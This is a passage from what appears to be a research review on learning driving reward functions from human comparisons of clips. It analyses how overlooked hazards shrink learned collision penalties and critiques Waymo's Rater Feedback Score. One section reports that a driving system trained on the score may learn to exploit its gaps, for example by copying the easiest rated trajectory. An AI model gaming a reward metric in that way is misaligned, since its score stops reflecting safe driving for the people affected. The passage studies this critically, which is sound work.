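| Medium urgency | 85.3 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Low urgency | 86.3 | 93.1 | 91.0 |

Lee and colleagues argue that the range of styles doesn't sacrifice safety, because the scores stay above a minimum. But the most hurried and roughest style scored 24 points lower than the neutral one. Part of the drop may come from the benchmark, in which other road users follow recorded paths and can't make way for a faster car. Even so, a rater who preferred the gentle styles would usually also be choosing the safer trajectory, and the choice alone wouldn't show whether the reason was gentleness or safety.

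*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the proposed experiment. In it, 32 people rode in a moving simulator that reproduced recordings from a real car. The car rounded a bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. In half the rides, a pedestrian then crossed in front of it. The car moved identically with and without the pedestrian, except that it waited longer while the pedestrian crossed. People turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they felt.

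The pedestrian made no significant difference with the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style. The car's motion was the same with and without the pedestrian, so people must have been responding to something else. The researchers think it was how much worse the consequences would be if the car failed to stop. This is the best evidence that people don't judge a ride by its smoothness alone.

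Expectations also affected how people felt. Before the last four rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant then found a ride more aggressive than before, and was surprised to learn that it was the same ride. The researchers also excluded a participant who said it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. Excluding that participant makes sense in a study of comfort, but a developer would want to know how many raters think this way.

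Van Elburg and colleagues contrast their results with a simulator study by Peintner and colleagues (2024), in which people didn't always prefer a defensive car to an aggressive one when pedestrians crossed. Their preference depended strongly on the type of crossing. That simulator didn't move, so people could see the aggressive driving but not feel it, much like a rater watching a clip.

The main weakness of the experiment by van Elburg and colleagues is that the dynamic car both gave a rougher ride and came closer to hitting the pedestrian, as its time to collision fell faster and reached a lower value. People may have disliked the late stop, the rough ride or both. Two more rides would help separate these explanations: one in which the calm car stops just short of the pedestrian, and one in which the dynamic car stops with plenty of room.

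## From mistaken comparisons to a mistaken collision penalty

A program that learns from comparisons receives only the raters' votes, with no record of which dangers they noticed. It interprets a lopsided vote as a strong preference and a close vote as a weak one. If many raters overlook a collision, the program will treat it as one they didn't much mind.

### The price of an overlooked cyclist

Suppose a rater notices the danger in a clip with probability q, and always rejects the clip after noticing. A rater who doesn't notice chooses for some other reason and picks the safer clip with probability p. The safer clip's share of the votes is then

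share = q + (1 − q)p.

The usual choice formula, run backwards, turns that share into a strength of preference:

β(R(safer) − R(riskier)) = ln(share / (1 − share)).

In the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, 20 of 21 people rejected the trajectory that hit a pedestrian, and 13 of 20 rejected the one that hit a cyclist. The strengths of these preferences, measured as log odds, are ln(20/1) = 3.0 and ln(13/7) = 0.62. A program that used them without correcting for mistaken votes would therefore penalize hitting a cyclist about a fifth as much as hitting a pedestrian.

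But people may not have seen the cyclist. If those who didn't notice a collision chose at random (p = 0.5), the votes imply that 30% of people noticed the collision with the cyclist and about 90% noticed the one with the pedestrian. In every row of the table below, anyone who notices the collision finds it completely unacceptable.

| Raters who notice | Votes for the safer clip | Apparent strength of preference |
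|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 70% | 85% | 1.73 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.94 |

The 30% estimate depends on the assumed value of p, because the vote alone can't determine both p and the share of people who noticed the cyclist. If people who missed the cyclist had another reason to prefer the safer path and chose it 60% of the time (p = 0.6), then only 12.5% of voters noticed the cyclist. If they chose it 30% of the time (p = 0.3), half noticed.

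Because the vote is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.82, and the strength could be anywhere from −0.27 (a slight preference for hitting the cyclist) to 1.5. More raters would narrow these ranges, but the estimated penalty would still be far too low. If 1,300 of 2,000 people rejected the collision, for example, the range for the strength would be 0.53 to 0.71.

The penalty can even come out with the wrong sign once the program takes other features into account. In another pair, both trajectories were safe and reached the target, and 19 of 21 people chose the one that was 12 grid steps shorter, which gives a preference strength of 2.25, or 0.19 per step. The path that avoided the cyclist was seven steps shorter than the one that hit the cyclist, so its length alone should have been worth 1.3. The total preference was only 0.62, so a program with just these two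 features would have to give the car a bonus of 0.7 for the collision. People don't really count steps like this, and a rule that always chose the shorter path matched only 38% of the votes in the experiment. But a weighted sum has to attribute a strange vote to one of its features, and the collision is the only one left here.

The learned collision penalty is weaker when the dangerous car is also faster and raters choose it whenever they miss the danger (p = 0). With the miss rates that Kosovicheva and colleagues found, its strength is 1.5 when half the clips contain a hazard and −0.28 when 1% do. The negative value means that the program would learn to seek out hazards, even though they are just as dangerous as those in the first set.

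Allowing for some random answers doesn't help much. If 10% of answers are random, the figure Christiano and colleagues use, the strength for the cyclist rises only from 0.62 to 0.69. The pedestrian vote, at 95.2%, is slightly above the highest share the formula now allows (95%), so the pedestrian penalty could grow without limit. The correction therefore widens the gap between pedestrian and cyclist. A useful correction would need a separate miss rate for each kind of hazard, which can't be estimated from the votes.

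### Raters who miss nothing

Perfect raters would remove these errors, but their unanimous votes still wouldn't measure how bad each trajectory was. All 21 people in the experiment rejected a trajectory that hit a car, and all 21 rejected one that drove onto a pavement. The formula gives ln(21/0), which is infinite, for both. We can tell that each was worse than its alternative, but not which of the two was worse or by how much. In practice, the program's limit on the size of the weights would determine how the two penalties compare.

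Pohl and colleagues also tested their ranking rule with its top two priorities swapped, so that reaching the target came before avoiding collisions and pavements. The swapped rule matched as many votes as the original, 124 of 146, because the two priorities never conflicted in any pair. The researchers say future scenarios should make safety conflict with progress, so that they can work out the size of the penalties.

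*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that if raters never make mistakes, even unlimited comparisons reveal only the order in which they rank trajectories. The usual method infers the sizes of the differences in reward from raters' mistakes. It assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the difference grows, in exactly the proportion the formula predicts. Most other patterns of mistakes wouldn't reveal these sizes.

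Even if people did make mistakes in exactly that way, crashes would be too bad to measure using their comparisons. Suppose one second of delay lowers a clip's score by 0.1, so 52.5% of raters choose a clip that is a second quicker. If a million people compared a crash with a safe drive and only one chose the crash, the estimated difference in score would be ln(999,999), or 13.8, which is equivalent to 138 seconds of delay. Doubling the number of raters would add at most another seven seconds.

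A developer needs to know the size of the collision penalty because driving decisions involve chances of a crash, not certain crashes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a simple example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares the outcomes will prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss in both cases, so a developer can't tell from their answers whether the risk is worth taking.

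Suppose overtaking saves five seconds and ends in a crash once in a million times. Raters comparing clips will prefer the successful overtake to waiting, and waiting to the crash. They would give the same answers whether the crash was as bad as a minute's delay or a century's. But overtaking is worthwhile only if the crash is less bad than five million seconds of delay, or about 58 days, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether it is worthwhile.

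### Six million clips for one crash

Crashes are too rare for a single clip to show a realistic chance of one. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 3.29 trillion miles of driving, or one every 533,000 miles. The AAA Foundation (2025), a road safety research group, reports that drivers averaged 31.1 miles and 60.4 minutes of driving a day in 2024. At that speed, a ten-second clip covers about 138 metres, so there is about one police-reported crash for every 6.2 million clips of ordinary driving.

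Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a clip that follows one particular car is more likely to contain a crash. The US National Safety Council lists a government estimate of 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, which works out to one crash per 3.5 million clips. The council's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles, or one crash per 1.6 million clips. Fatal crashes occur in about one clip per billion.

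Watching 3.5 million clips would take a person more than three years at eight hours a day. If one way of driving crashed at the average rate and another crashed twice as often, a rater shown one ordinary clip of each would see a crash in about one pair in 1.2 million. A developer can add staged crashes to the set, but raters would then only confirm that crashing is worse than not crashing.

### The crash rate a reward would accept

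Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to check whether a collision penalty is large enough. They imagine three trips. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it crashes halfway. In the last, it stays parked. For some chance of a crash, c, setting off scores exactly the same as staying parked:

R(parked) = (1 − c)R(arrival) + cR(crash).

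A car that maximises the reward will set off whenever its chance of a crash is lower than c. For example, if arriving scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, then c is 10/60, so the car will accept a crash on up to one trip in six. Knox and colleagues convert this into distance by counting five full trips for every trip that ends halfway in a crash. If a full trip is 10 kilometres, the car would accept one crash every 55 kilometres.

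They could calculate this figure for nine reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. Even the most cautious would have accepted crashes 4,666 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Seven scored even a certain crash above staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world standards apply only to the other eight.

Another reward function, for crossing junctions, including some where the car's view was blocked, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision. Ignoring a small time penalty, trying to cross had a positive expected reward as long as fewer than one attempt in 11 ended in a collision. A penalty ten times the reward may have looked strict to a person reading the formula.

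Knox and colleagues say the collision penalty can start low and rise to its proper value as the car improves. A car that is still learning crashes often, and if the penalty is too high, it may learn only to stay parked. This is a practical reason to start with a low penalty, but it doesn't seem to justify keeping it low, since the difficulty of training a car doesn't change how bad a crash is.

The test applied to these nine hand-written reward functions also works on a learned one. The votes give penalties of 3.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.62 for hitting a cyclist. If each second of delay again carries a penalty of 0.1, a manoeuvre that saves five seconds is worth 0.5. The car would make that manoeuvre as long as its chance of hitting a pedestrian was below one in six, or its chance of hitting a cyclist was below four in five. Overlooking the cyclist made the cyclist penalty about five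 times too small relative to the pedestrian penalty, but even the pedestrian penalty is far too low.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money instead. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, a death is as bad as 580,000 hours of delay, and saving five seconds justifies at most about a one in 400 million chance of death. People can dispute both prices, but they would then be debating how heavily a collision should weigh against delay, which the votes on clips didn't measure.

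### Judging the outcome or the decision

The calculations so far assume that raters add up the good and bad things that happen in a clip and prefer the higher total. This is the summed-reward model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that people judge decisions instead, by how far the driving fell short of the best that was possible. They call the shortfall regret. When chance plays no part, it is

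regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward the car could still earn from that moment on. In the choice formula, the clip with less regret takes the place of the clip with more reward.

In one example, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another clip shows a car that is about to hit a wall but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −5 for a scrape, −100 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The total is 0 for the speeding car and −5 for the other car, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will prefer the speeding car. The regret model predicts the opposite. The speeding car could have avoided the wall when the clip began, but by the end the crash is unavoidable, so its regret is 100. The other car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0.

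To separate bad decisions from bad luck, the researchers use a fuller version that compares each action's average result with that of the best action. In the earlier example of a parked van, slowing down adds 2.4 seconds, and a child steps out once in 10,000 passes. If hitting the child is as bad as 100,000 seconds of delay, passing fast is, on average, as bad as 10 seconds of delay. Its regret is therefore 7.6 seconds even in clips where nobody steps out, whereas a summed-reward rater would prefer the fast car in all of those clips.

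People who show outcome bias approve of a risky drive because it ended well, so they seem to be judging by summed reward. A program that assumed regret would wrongly infer from their answers that passing the van at speed was the best driving, and so that hidden children hardly mattered. Careful raters cause trouble for a program that assumes summed reward. If they reject the fast car although nothing happened, the program has to penalise something in the clip, such as speed near vans. The car would then slow down near vans, which is good, but the program wouldn't have learned a collision penalty that also applied to a blind bend.

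Neither model accounts for a rater missing a collision, so under either one the cyclist vote would count as evidence that the collision wasn't very bad.

Judging actions by regret can reveal trade-offs that judging them by outcome does not. In the example with the even chance of losing 10, someone who judges by regret will prefer the risky action, even when it loses, if the possible win is 11. If the possible win is 9, they will prefer the safe action, even when the risky one wins. Their preference changes at a possible win of 10, where the two actions are equally good on average. But they can judge this way only because they know the odds. A rater would have to know how often children step out from behind vans, and the program would learn from the rater's belief about this rather than from the clip.

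Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who watched short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer people actually chose. The difference is real but modest, and with enough data both models led to near-optimal driving.

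The experiment provides little evidence about rare dangers. The researchers had taught people the dollar value of everything in the game, and the van's moves involved no chance. They also discarded the data of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting it, taking this as a sign of confusion or inattention. That is sensible in a game with a known right answer, but it removes the kind of mistake that seven people made about the cyclist.

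The summed-reward model has another weakness that affects crashes directly. If both clips in every pair last equally long, adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine whether a second of driving is worth +1 or −1. Suppose the program assigns −1 to each second, a crash is worth −50 and ends the trip, and the car has 60 seconds to go. Finishing the trip would total −60, so crashing at once scores higher. If each second is worth +1, the car scores higher by continuing to drive, perhaps without ever arriving.

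### Checking the reward against the raters

Knox, Allievi and colleagues see no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing what it should be. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a partial answer, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's:

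coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The researchers illustrate the coefficient with the same scores as above: 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its average score is 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

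The coefficient reveals the weak penalty here only because someone was asked about a gamble. With just the three definite outcomes, the reward function would score a perfect 1. Clips always show definite outcomes, so a check based on clips would pass a reward function that treats crashing on one trip in six as acceptable. In a longer list, the one revealing pair would also barely affect the coefficient, which would be 0.99 if 147 of 148 pairs agreed. Similarly, two models in the Reasonable Crowd study had high overall accuracy but ranked hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle.

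Raters' mistakes also affect the check. Suppose they judge 100 pairs in which the quicker car is also the more dangerous one, and in 57 they miss the danger and prefer the quicker car. A reward function that always ranked the safer car higher would score −0.14, while one that always ranked the dangerous car higher would score +0.14, so a developer who relied on the coefficient would pick the wrong function. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the result may mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect their beliefs, and that a narrow set of trajectories can hide faults elsewhere.

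Within those limits, the coefficient can be useful. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 specialists adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Spacecraft trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the specialist had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, but the difference was statistically significant.

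The researchers then turned the coefficient into a training method, Soft-TAC. The usual method keeps adjusting the weights as long as an answer strongly contradicts them. Soft-TAC largely ignores such an answer, so a few bad mistakes affect the weights less. In the idealised case, where only the order of the two rewards matters, the researchers prove that wrong answers don't change the best solution if fewer than half the answers for each pair are wrong.

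The cyclist vote, with 35% wrong, would meet that condition. Soft-TAC would then learn that hitting the cyclist was worse than avoiding them, and the misleading 0.62 would no longer matter. But Soft-TAC would not provide a correct value to replace it, because any penalty that produces the right order counts as a perfect solution. The guarantee also doesn't apply where most raters miss a danger and prefer the quicker car.

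Results from the racing game Gran Turismo 7 show how much the size of a weight can depend on the method. When both methods used the same 1,429 comparisons favouring faster laps, the usual method gave progress along the track a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC gave it 7.0. When both used the same set of comparisons favouring timid driving, the usual method set the collision penalty at 0.8 and Soft-TAC set it at 2.4. The other weights were fixed, so these differences aren't just a change of scale.

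### What optimisation does with a cheap collision

A low collision penalty might do little harm if the car kept driving as it did in the clips. But developers train the car to maximize its reward, so it will take any risk that the reward makes worthwhile.

Suppose a car is choosing how much room to leave a cyclist. Each extra metre costs k in lost time and effort, and a collision costs K. The chance of a collision falls as the gap g grows, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 centimetres:

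chance = c₀ × exp(−g/0.2).

The car chooses the gap that makes K × chance + k × g as small as possible. Setting the slope to zero gives

chance at the best gap = 0.2k/K.

So the chance of a collision is inversely proportional to the penalty. If the penalty is a fifth of what it should be, the car will hit cyclists five times as often, but the gap it leaves will be only 32 centimetres narrower (0.2 × ln 5 metres). Raters who compared clips of the retrained car with clips of the old one might not see any difference, or might prefer the new car because it holds a straighter line. The exact numbers depend on the assumed rate at which danger falls with distance, but a barely visible change in driving can easily mean a large change in risk.

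This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Knox, Allievi and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 driving studies they reviewed rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A reward for not changing lanes can keep a car in its lane when it should move away from a pedestrian. In the racing study among the 19, the reward encouraged the car to stay near the middle of the track, so it kept steering back there and didn't take the best line.

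The Gran Turismo experiments provide more direct evidence about collisions. Muslimani, Du and colleagues compared races that differed in how aggressively the cars drove, and labelled the more aggressive race as better for one reward function and worse for another. The program learned only the weights for overtaking and collisions.

| Comparisons and method | Reward for overtaking | Penalty for collisions |
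|---|---|---|
| Game's default reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive preferred, usual method | 1.4 | Near 0 |
| Aggressive preferred, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid preferred, usual method | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid preferred, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

The researchers trained new cars on these rewards and raced them against 19 opponents. Cars trained on the aggressive Soft-TAC reward had significantly more collisions than those trained on the default reward, and left the track more often. They didn't make significantly more overtaking attempts or finish in a better place, so the extra collisions came with little of what the reward encouraged. Cars trained on the timid Soft-TAC reward collided less than the default cars but finished further back.

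These labels were deliberate, because the researchers wanted an aggressive car and treated collisions as a sign of aggression. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the collision penalty is near zero, but not how often raters' oversights make it that low. The reward for overtaking also rose when the collision penalty fell, so it may have caused some of the extra collisions. And the consequences of bumping another car can be acceptable in a race when they wouldn't be on a street.

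No published driving experiment appears to have measured both how the hazards that raters miss change the learned collision penalty and how that penalty changes the number of crashes. Researchers could start by simulating raters who overlook 10%, 40% or 70% of cyclists, then learn a reward from each set of answers and count how many cyclists the resulting cars hit in simulation.

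## Ways of asking raters that bring out risk

Developers can change which scenes raters see, how much of each scene they see, which questions they answer and how the answers count. Each change fixes only some of the failures described so far. A clearer drawing helps people notice a cyclist, for example, but makes no difference to a rater who notices the cyclist and still prefers the quicker car.

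### Waymo's rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the self-driving car company Waymo, with 4,021 twenty-second recordings of unusual situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or an animal on the road. In a test on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, automatic filters kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03%. Raters therefore see something unusual in almost every scene, so they should be less likely to overlook hazards than if hazards were rare.

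For each recording, a labeller first picks the critical moment. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, a program narrows these down to about a dozen, and labellers choose three that differ from each other, including at least one good one. Trained raters then score each of the three from 0 to 10. They have a map, the camera images and labels for all road users, and can move back and forth in time to see how each trajectory would have fitted with what the other road users did next.

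Letting raters step forward to the moment when two paths cross should help a lot with clearly visible near misses. People are poor at estimating when a car will arrive, and raters who can see that moment don't have to estimate it.

This method is less helpful for hidden hazards. Raters know whether, for example, someone came out from behind a van, so hindsight can affect their scores. Labellers also start all three trajectories at the earliest moment when the event is visible and the recorded car has begun to respond, so a car gets no credit for slowing down before the event was visible.

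The recorded future also depends on what the recorded car did. If a cyclist braked because the car pulled out, the cyclist brakes at that same moment in every trajectory the rater sees. A trajectory that pulls out a second later may look safer than it would have been, because the cyclist would actually have kept riding and been closer.

### What a safety fault costs

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more at their discretion if several faults occur together. Collisions and near misses both count as safety faults and have the same standard deduction.

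| Driving | Standard deductions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes needlessly and hesitates | 1 + 1 | 8 |
| Passes a cyclist too closely | 2 | 8 |
| Hits a cyclist, with no other fault | 2 | 8 |
| Reacts late, breaks the law and hits a cyclist | 2 + 2 + 2 | 4 |

Raters would probably find more than one fault in a collision and use their discretion. But then the penalty would depend on each rater's sense of how bad the collision was, which a rubric is supposed to standardise.

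The rubric makes raters consider safety but gives it little weight. Suppose a car can either wait and lose one point for inefficiency, or go and risk losing two points for a safety fault. Going has the higher expected score if the chance of a fault is below one in two. Even if a collision lost the car all ten points, going would have the higher expected score whenever the chance of a collision was below one in ten.

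Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, but a car that reacts late and then nearly hits a pedestrian could still score 6. The total also doesn't show why points were deducted, so a developer who sees an 8 can't tell whether the car had a near miss or hesitated twice. Recording the deductions separately would let developers decide how much a safety fault should count.

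### The Rater Feedback Score

A new driving system will rarely produce exactly one of the three rated trajectories. Xu and colleagues therefore score it by how close it comes to them, using the Rater Feedback Score. They compare the car's position after three and five seconds with each rated trajectory, and calculate

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where s is the raters' score for that trajectory. To find d, they divide the sideways error by the error allowed in that direction, do the same for the error along the road, and take the larger result. The allowances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. They apply in full when the rated trajectory starts at 11 metres per second or more, and shrink to half at very low speeds. At each of the two times, the best result from the three rated trajectories counts. The final score is the average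 for the two times, or 4 if the average is lower.

These allowances are large enough that a trajectory ending in a collision can score as well as one that avoids it. Suppose a trajectory rated 10 starts at 11 metres per second, brakes at 2.2 metres per second squared and stops five metres short of a pedestrian. A second car starts from the same point at the same speed but brakes at 1.64 metres per second squared, and after 4.4 seconds it hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. It is 2.5 metres ahead of the first car after three seconds and 7 metres ahead after five. Both gaps are within the allowances, so the second trajectory also scores 10.

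The minimum score of 4 limits how much very bad driving can lower a system's average. Near a trajectory rated 10, the score falls to 4 once the error is about 1.4 times the allowance. Beyond that, a car slightly too far to one side gets the same score as one that drives into a wall. A system that scored 8 in 99 scenes and drove into a wall in the hundredth would average 7.96. In a test by Xu and colleagues, giving a system more camera views raised its score by 0.08, twice the 0.04 that the crash would take off the average.

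*NTR* (2026), which uses the score to test a driving system, describes a slightly different calculation. The nearest rated trajectory determines the score, rather than the best result, and the floor applies only outside the allowance. A car that copied a trajectory rated 2 would then score 2, while a car that drove far from every rated trajectory would score 4.

Xu and colleagues checked the score by comparing versions of one system that they expected to get steadily better, and the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. They also show examples in which the score looks sensible. However, they do not report how well raters agreed or compare the ratings with an independent measure of risk, so the reliability of the ratings and their validity for collision risk are unknown.

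### Training on the score

Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026 but has kept its leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. Researchers also use the score for training. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine, a system whose developers used the score as its reward, reached 7.986, the highest of the methods they describe. *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026) also bases its training objective on the score.

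Gaps in the score matter more in training, because a system may learn to exploit them. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two. A trajectory can wander between the two scored moments, and a system can learn to copy whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. For training, the researchers therefore score the position every second and combine the three ratings using fixed weights. With scoring every second, a swerve would be more likely to lower the score, but the car that hit the pedestrian in the example would probably still get full marks, because it stays close to the first car throughout.

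Researchers disagree about how well the score reflects safety. The score falls steeply outside the allowance, which is why *FROST-Drive* (2026) praises its strong emphasis on safety. But it falls just as steeply when the car has moved away from a cyclist as when it has moved towards one.

Sun and colleagues found added threats in 40% of the trajectories in the top band. In one of their scenes, the expert driver stayed still for all five seconds, while the trajectory with full marks crept into the junction. In another, a car heading for the edge of the road on a sharp turn still scored 10.

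However, their "threats" include much more than collision risk. They found at least one threat in 65% of the trajectories from their version of Poutine, but the collision category accounted for only 17%, while the largest category, low-quality driving, accounted for 33%. The 40% figure shows that the score misses a lot of what these researchers object to, but the share of top-scoring trajectories with a serious collision risk is probably much smaller.

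Another of their criticisms is weaker than it looks because it compares groups of different sizes. The worst tenth of scenes by the Rater Feedback Score overlapped by only 25% between two driving systems, compared with 73% for scenes with added threats. But the researchers found threats in about half of all scenes, and larger groups naturally overlap more. When they took the worst half by the score, the overlap was 70%.

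Some developers have started to replace the raters. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model choose the best of 12 trajectories in each scene. Training on its choices gave a Rater Feedback Score of 8.16, compared with 8.01 for training on human preferences. They suggest that noise in the human data may explain the difference, but the model also supplied 11 preference pairs per scene, while people supplied only three. In one example, a pedestrian had almost finished crossing the road, and the system trained on the model's choices drove less cautiously than the other systems. The researchers call this more efficient and human-like, which may well be right, but the Rater Feedback Score is based on closeness to three human-rated trajectories and can't show whether the driving was safe.

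### Asking about safety first

Developers can ask about safety separately, so that a rater who sees a danger doesn't have to weigh it against a smooth or quick ride. Sun and colleagues do this by asking whether the system adds threats compared with an expert's trajectory. The comparison gives raters a clear standard, and they took only five to seven seconds on average to answer. But if the expert and the system both drive too fast past a parked van, the correct answer is still that the system has added no threat.

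In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether each of two clips was safe. If a rater said both were, they then asked which one the rater preferred. The answers about safety serve as the justification for the choice, so raters don't have to write anything.

The method also changes how much each answer counts. If both clips are safe, the program treats the preference as if 75% of raters had shared it, and if only one is safe, as if all of them had chosen that one. In the usual choice formula, 75% implies a reward difference of 1.1, while a unanimous choice pushes the difference up without limit. How far safety outweighs other preferences therefore depends on the developers' choice of weights, not on the raters' error rate. If both clips are unsafe, the program treats them as equal, so it wouldn't learn that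 hitting a cyclist is worse than scraping a kerb.

The researchers tested this in a simple racing game seen from above, where leaving the road counted as unsafe. When safety answers and ordinary preferences had the same weight, the trained car spent 6.3% of its time on the grass or kerb. With the extra weight on safety, it spent almost no time there, although its score fell by 13%, from 2,423 to 2,097. The car slowed down for bends instead of cutting across the grass.

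The researchers describe equal weights as equivalent to asking for preferences without safety questions, so the improvement seems to come from counting the safety answers more heavily rather than from raters noticing more. The result is good evidence for a better way to learn the penalty, but not for a better way to draw raters' attention to danger.

The method also depends on raters noticing the danger. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately made 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips wrong, the car still stayed on the road almost all the time. When the wrong answers involved an unsafe clip, the method was somewhat resistant to error rates up to 10% but eventually failed. In the experiments with brief dashcam clips, people missed at least 16% of hazards, even when half the clips contained one.

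A second person labelled the same pairs and disagreed with the first on only 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of the other pairs. This is encouraging, but a car on the grass is much easier to see from above than most road hazards.

When there are several hazards, raters pick the most serious reason from a list, and developers give each reason its own weight. In a version of the game with other cars and potholes, lowering the weight for collisions with cars from 1 to 0.98 led to more of these collisions. It also led to more contact with potholes, because the collisions often pushed the car into a pothole. Developers would therefore need to test how the weights interact before relying on them.

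### Reasons, doubts and a second look

Asking raters which feature decided their choice can keep a program from inferring the wrong preference. Suppose a rater picks a slower car that also leaves a cyclist more room. If the rater says that speed was the reason, the program shouldn't treat the choice as evidence about the gap between car and cyclist. In the seven-feature study, raters answered more consistently when they named a feature, although the pairs they compared may have been easier. No study appears to have tested whether asking for a feature helps people notice hazards.

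Raters choosing from a fixed list can't pick a hazard that the developers forgot. Asking them to explain in their own words could reveal such hazards, and would also show when several raters had misread the same drawing. Neither the seven-feature study nor the experiment by Kazantzidis and colleagues tried this.

Raters could also have the option to answer "I cannot tell". This should not count as a tie, because the program treats tied trajectories as equally good. Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip a pair if the clips were unclear, and had a separate answer for clips that were equally good or equally bad. Sun and colleagues offered "Not Sure" for scenes in which people couldn't make a fair comparison.

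The vote on the cyclist in the bird's-eye drawing shows how letting people say they can't tell could help. Suppose six of the 20 people noticed the collision and the other 14 guessed and split evenly, giving the actual result of 13 to 7. If half of those 14 had said they couldn't tell, the expected vote would have been 9.5 to 3.5, and the strength of the preference would have risen from 0.62 to 1.0. But this works only for people who know they are unsure. Someone who is confident that the road is clear will still vote.

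Neither study tested whether the remaining answers became more accurate. Before the rating began, Sun and colleagues also removed scenes where it was obviously uncertain what would happen next. This probably made the labels cleaner, but it may have removed some of the scenes where a hidden hazard mattered most.

Replay and extra viewpoints can help if a clip shows a danger too briefly or from a bad angle. Sun and colleagues let raters replay the previous second, look at three views ahead and three behind, and use a magnifier. Some raters still missed small deviations, including one towards traffic cones, when they didn't use the magnifier carefully.

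The outside raters who struggled to picture the car's movement might have been helped more by an animation from the driver's seat than by another still view. No study appears to have compared the same raters' answers with and without replay or extra views, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Several versions of the same scene

A clip shows only one outcome, even from a better view. Developers could instead show raters each way of driving in several simulated versions of a scene.

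In the earlier example of a parked van, the car travelling at 50 km/h needs 27.7 metres to stop, and the car travelling at 30 km/h needs 13.3 metres. A developer could make eight clips of each car, with a child stepping out 5 metres ahead in the first clip, 10 metres ahead in the second, and so on up to 40 metres. The faster car would hit the child in five clips and the slower car in two. Raters could then see the difference in risk without having to imagine a child.

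The raters would also need to know that a child steps out only once in 10,000 passes. They could compare the two sets of eight clips knowing both that figure and that the slower car loses 2.4 seconds. This comparison is close to the real decision, although people may find it hard to weigh such a small chance.

No published study appears to have tried this with raters of driving trajectories, but Kazantzidis and colleagues showed that people can quickly create dangerous clips in simulation. Their program learned to imitate the racing game from recordings, and a person then drove in the imitation for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Some of the clips contained visual errors, which raters could skip. Errors in how a simulated child or cyclist moves would be harder to spot and could mislead raters about the risk.

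### Taking collisions out of the vote

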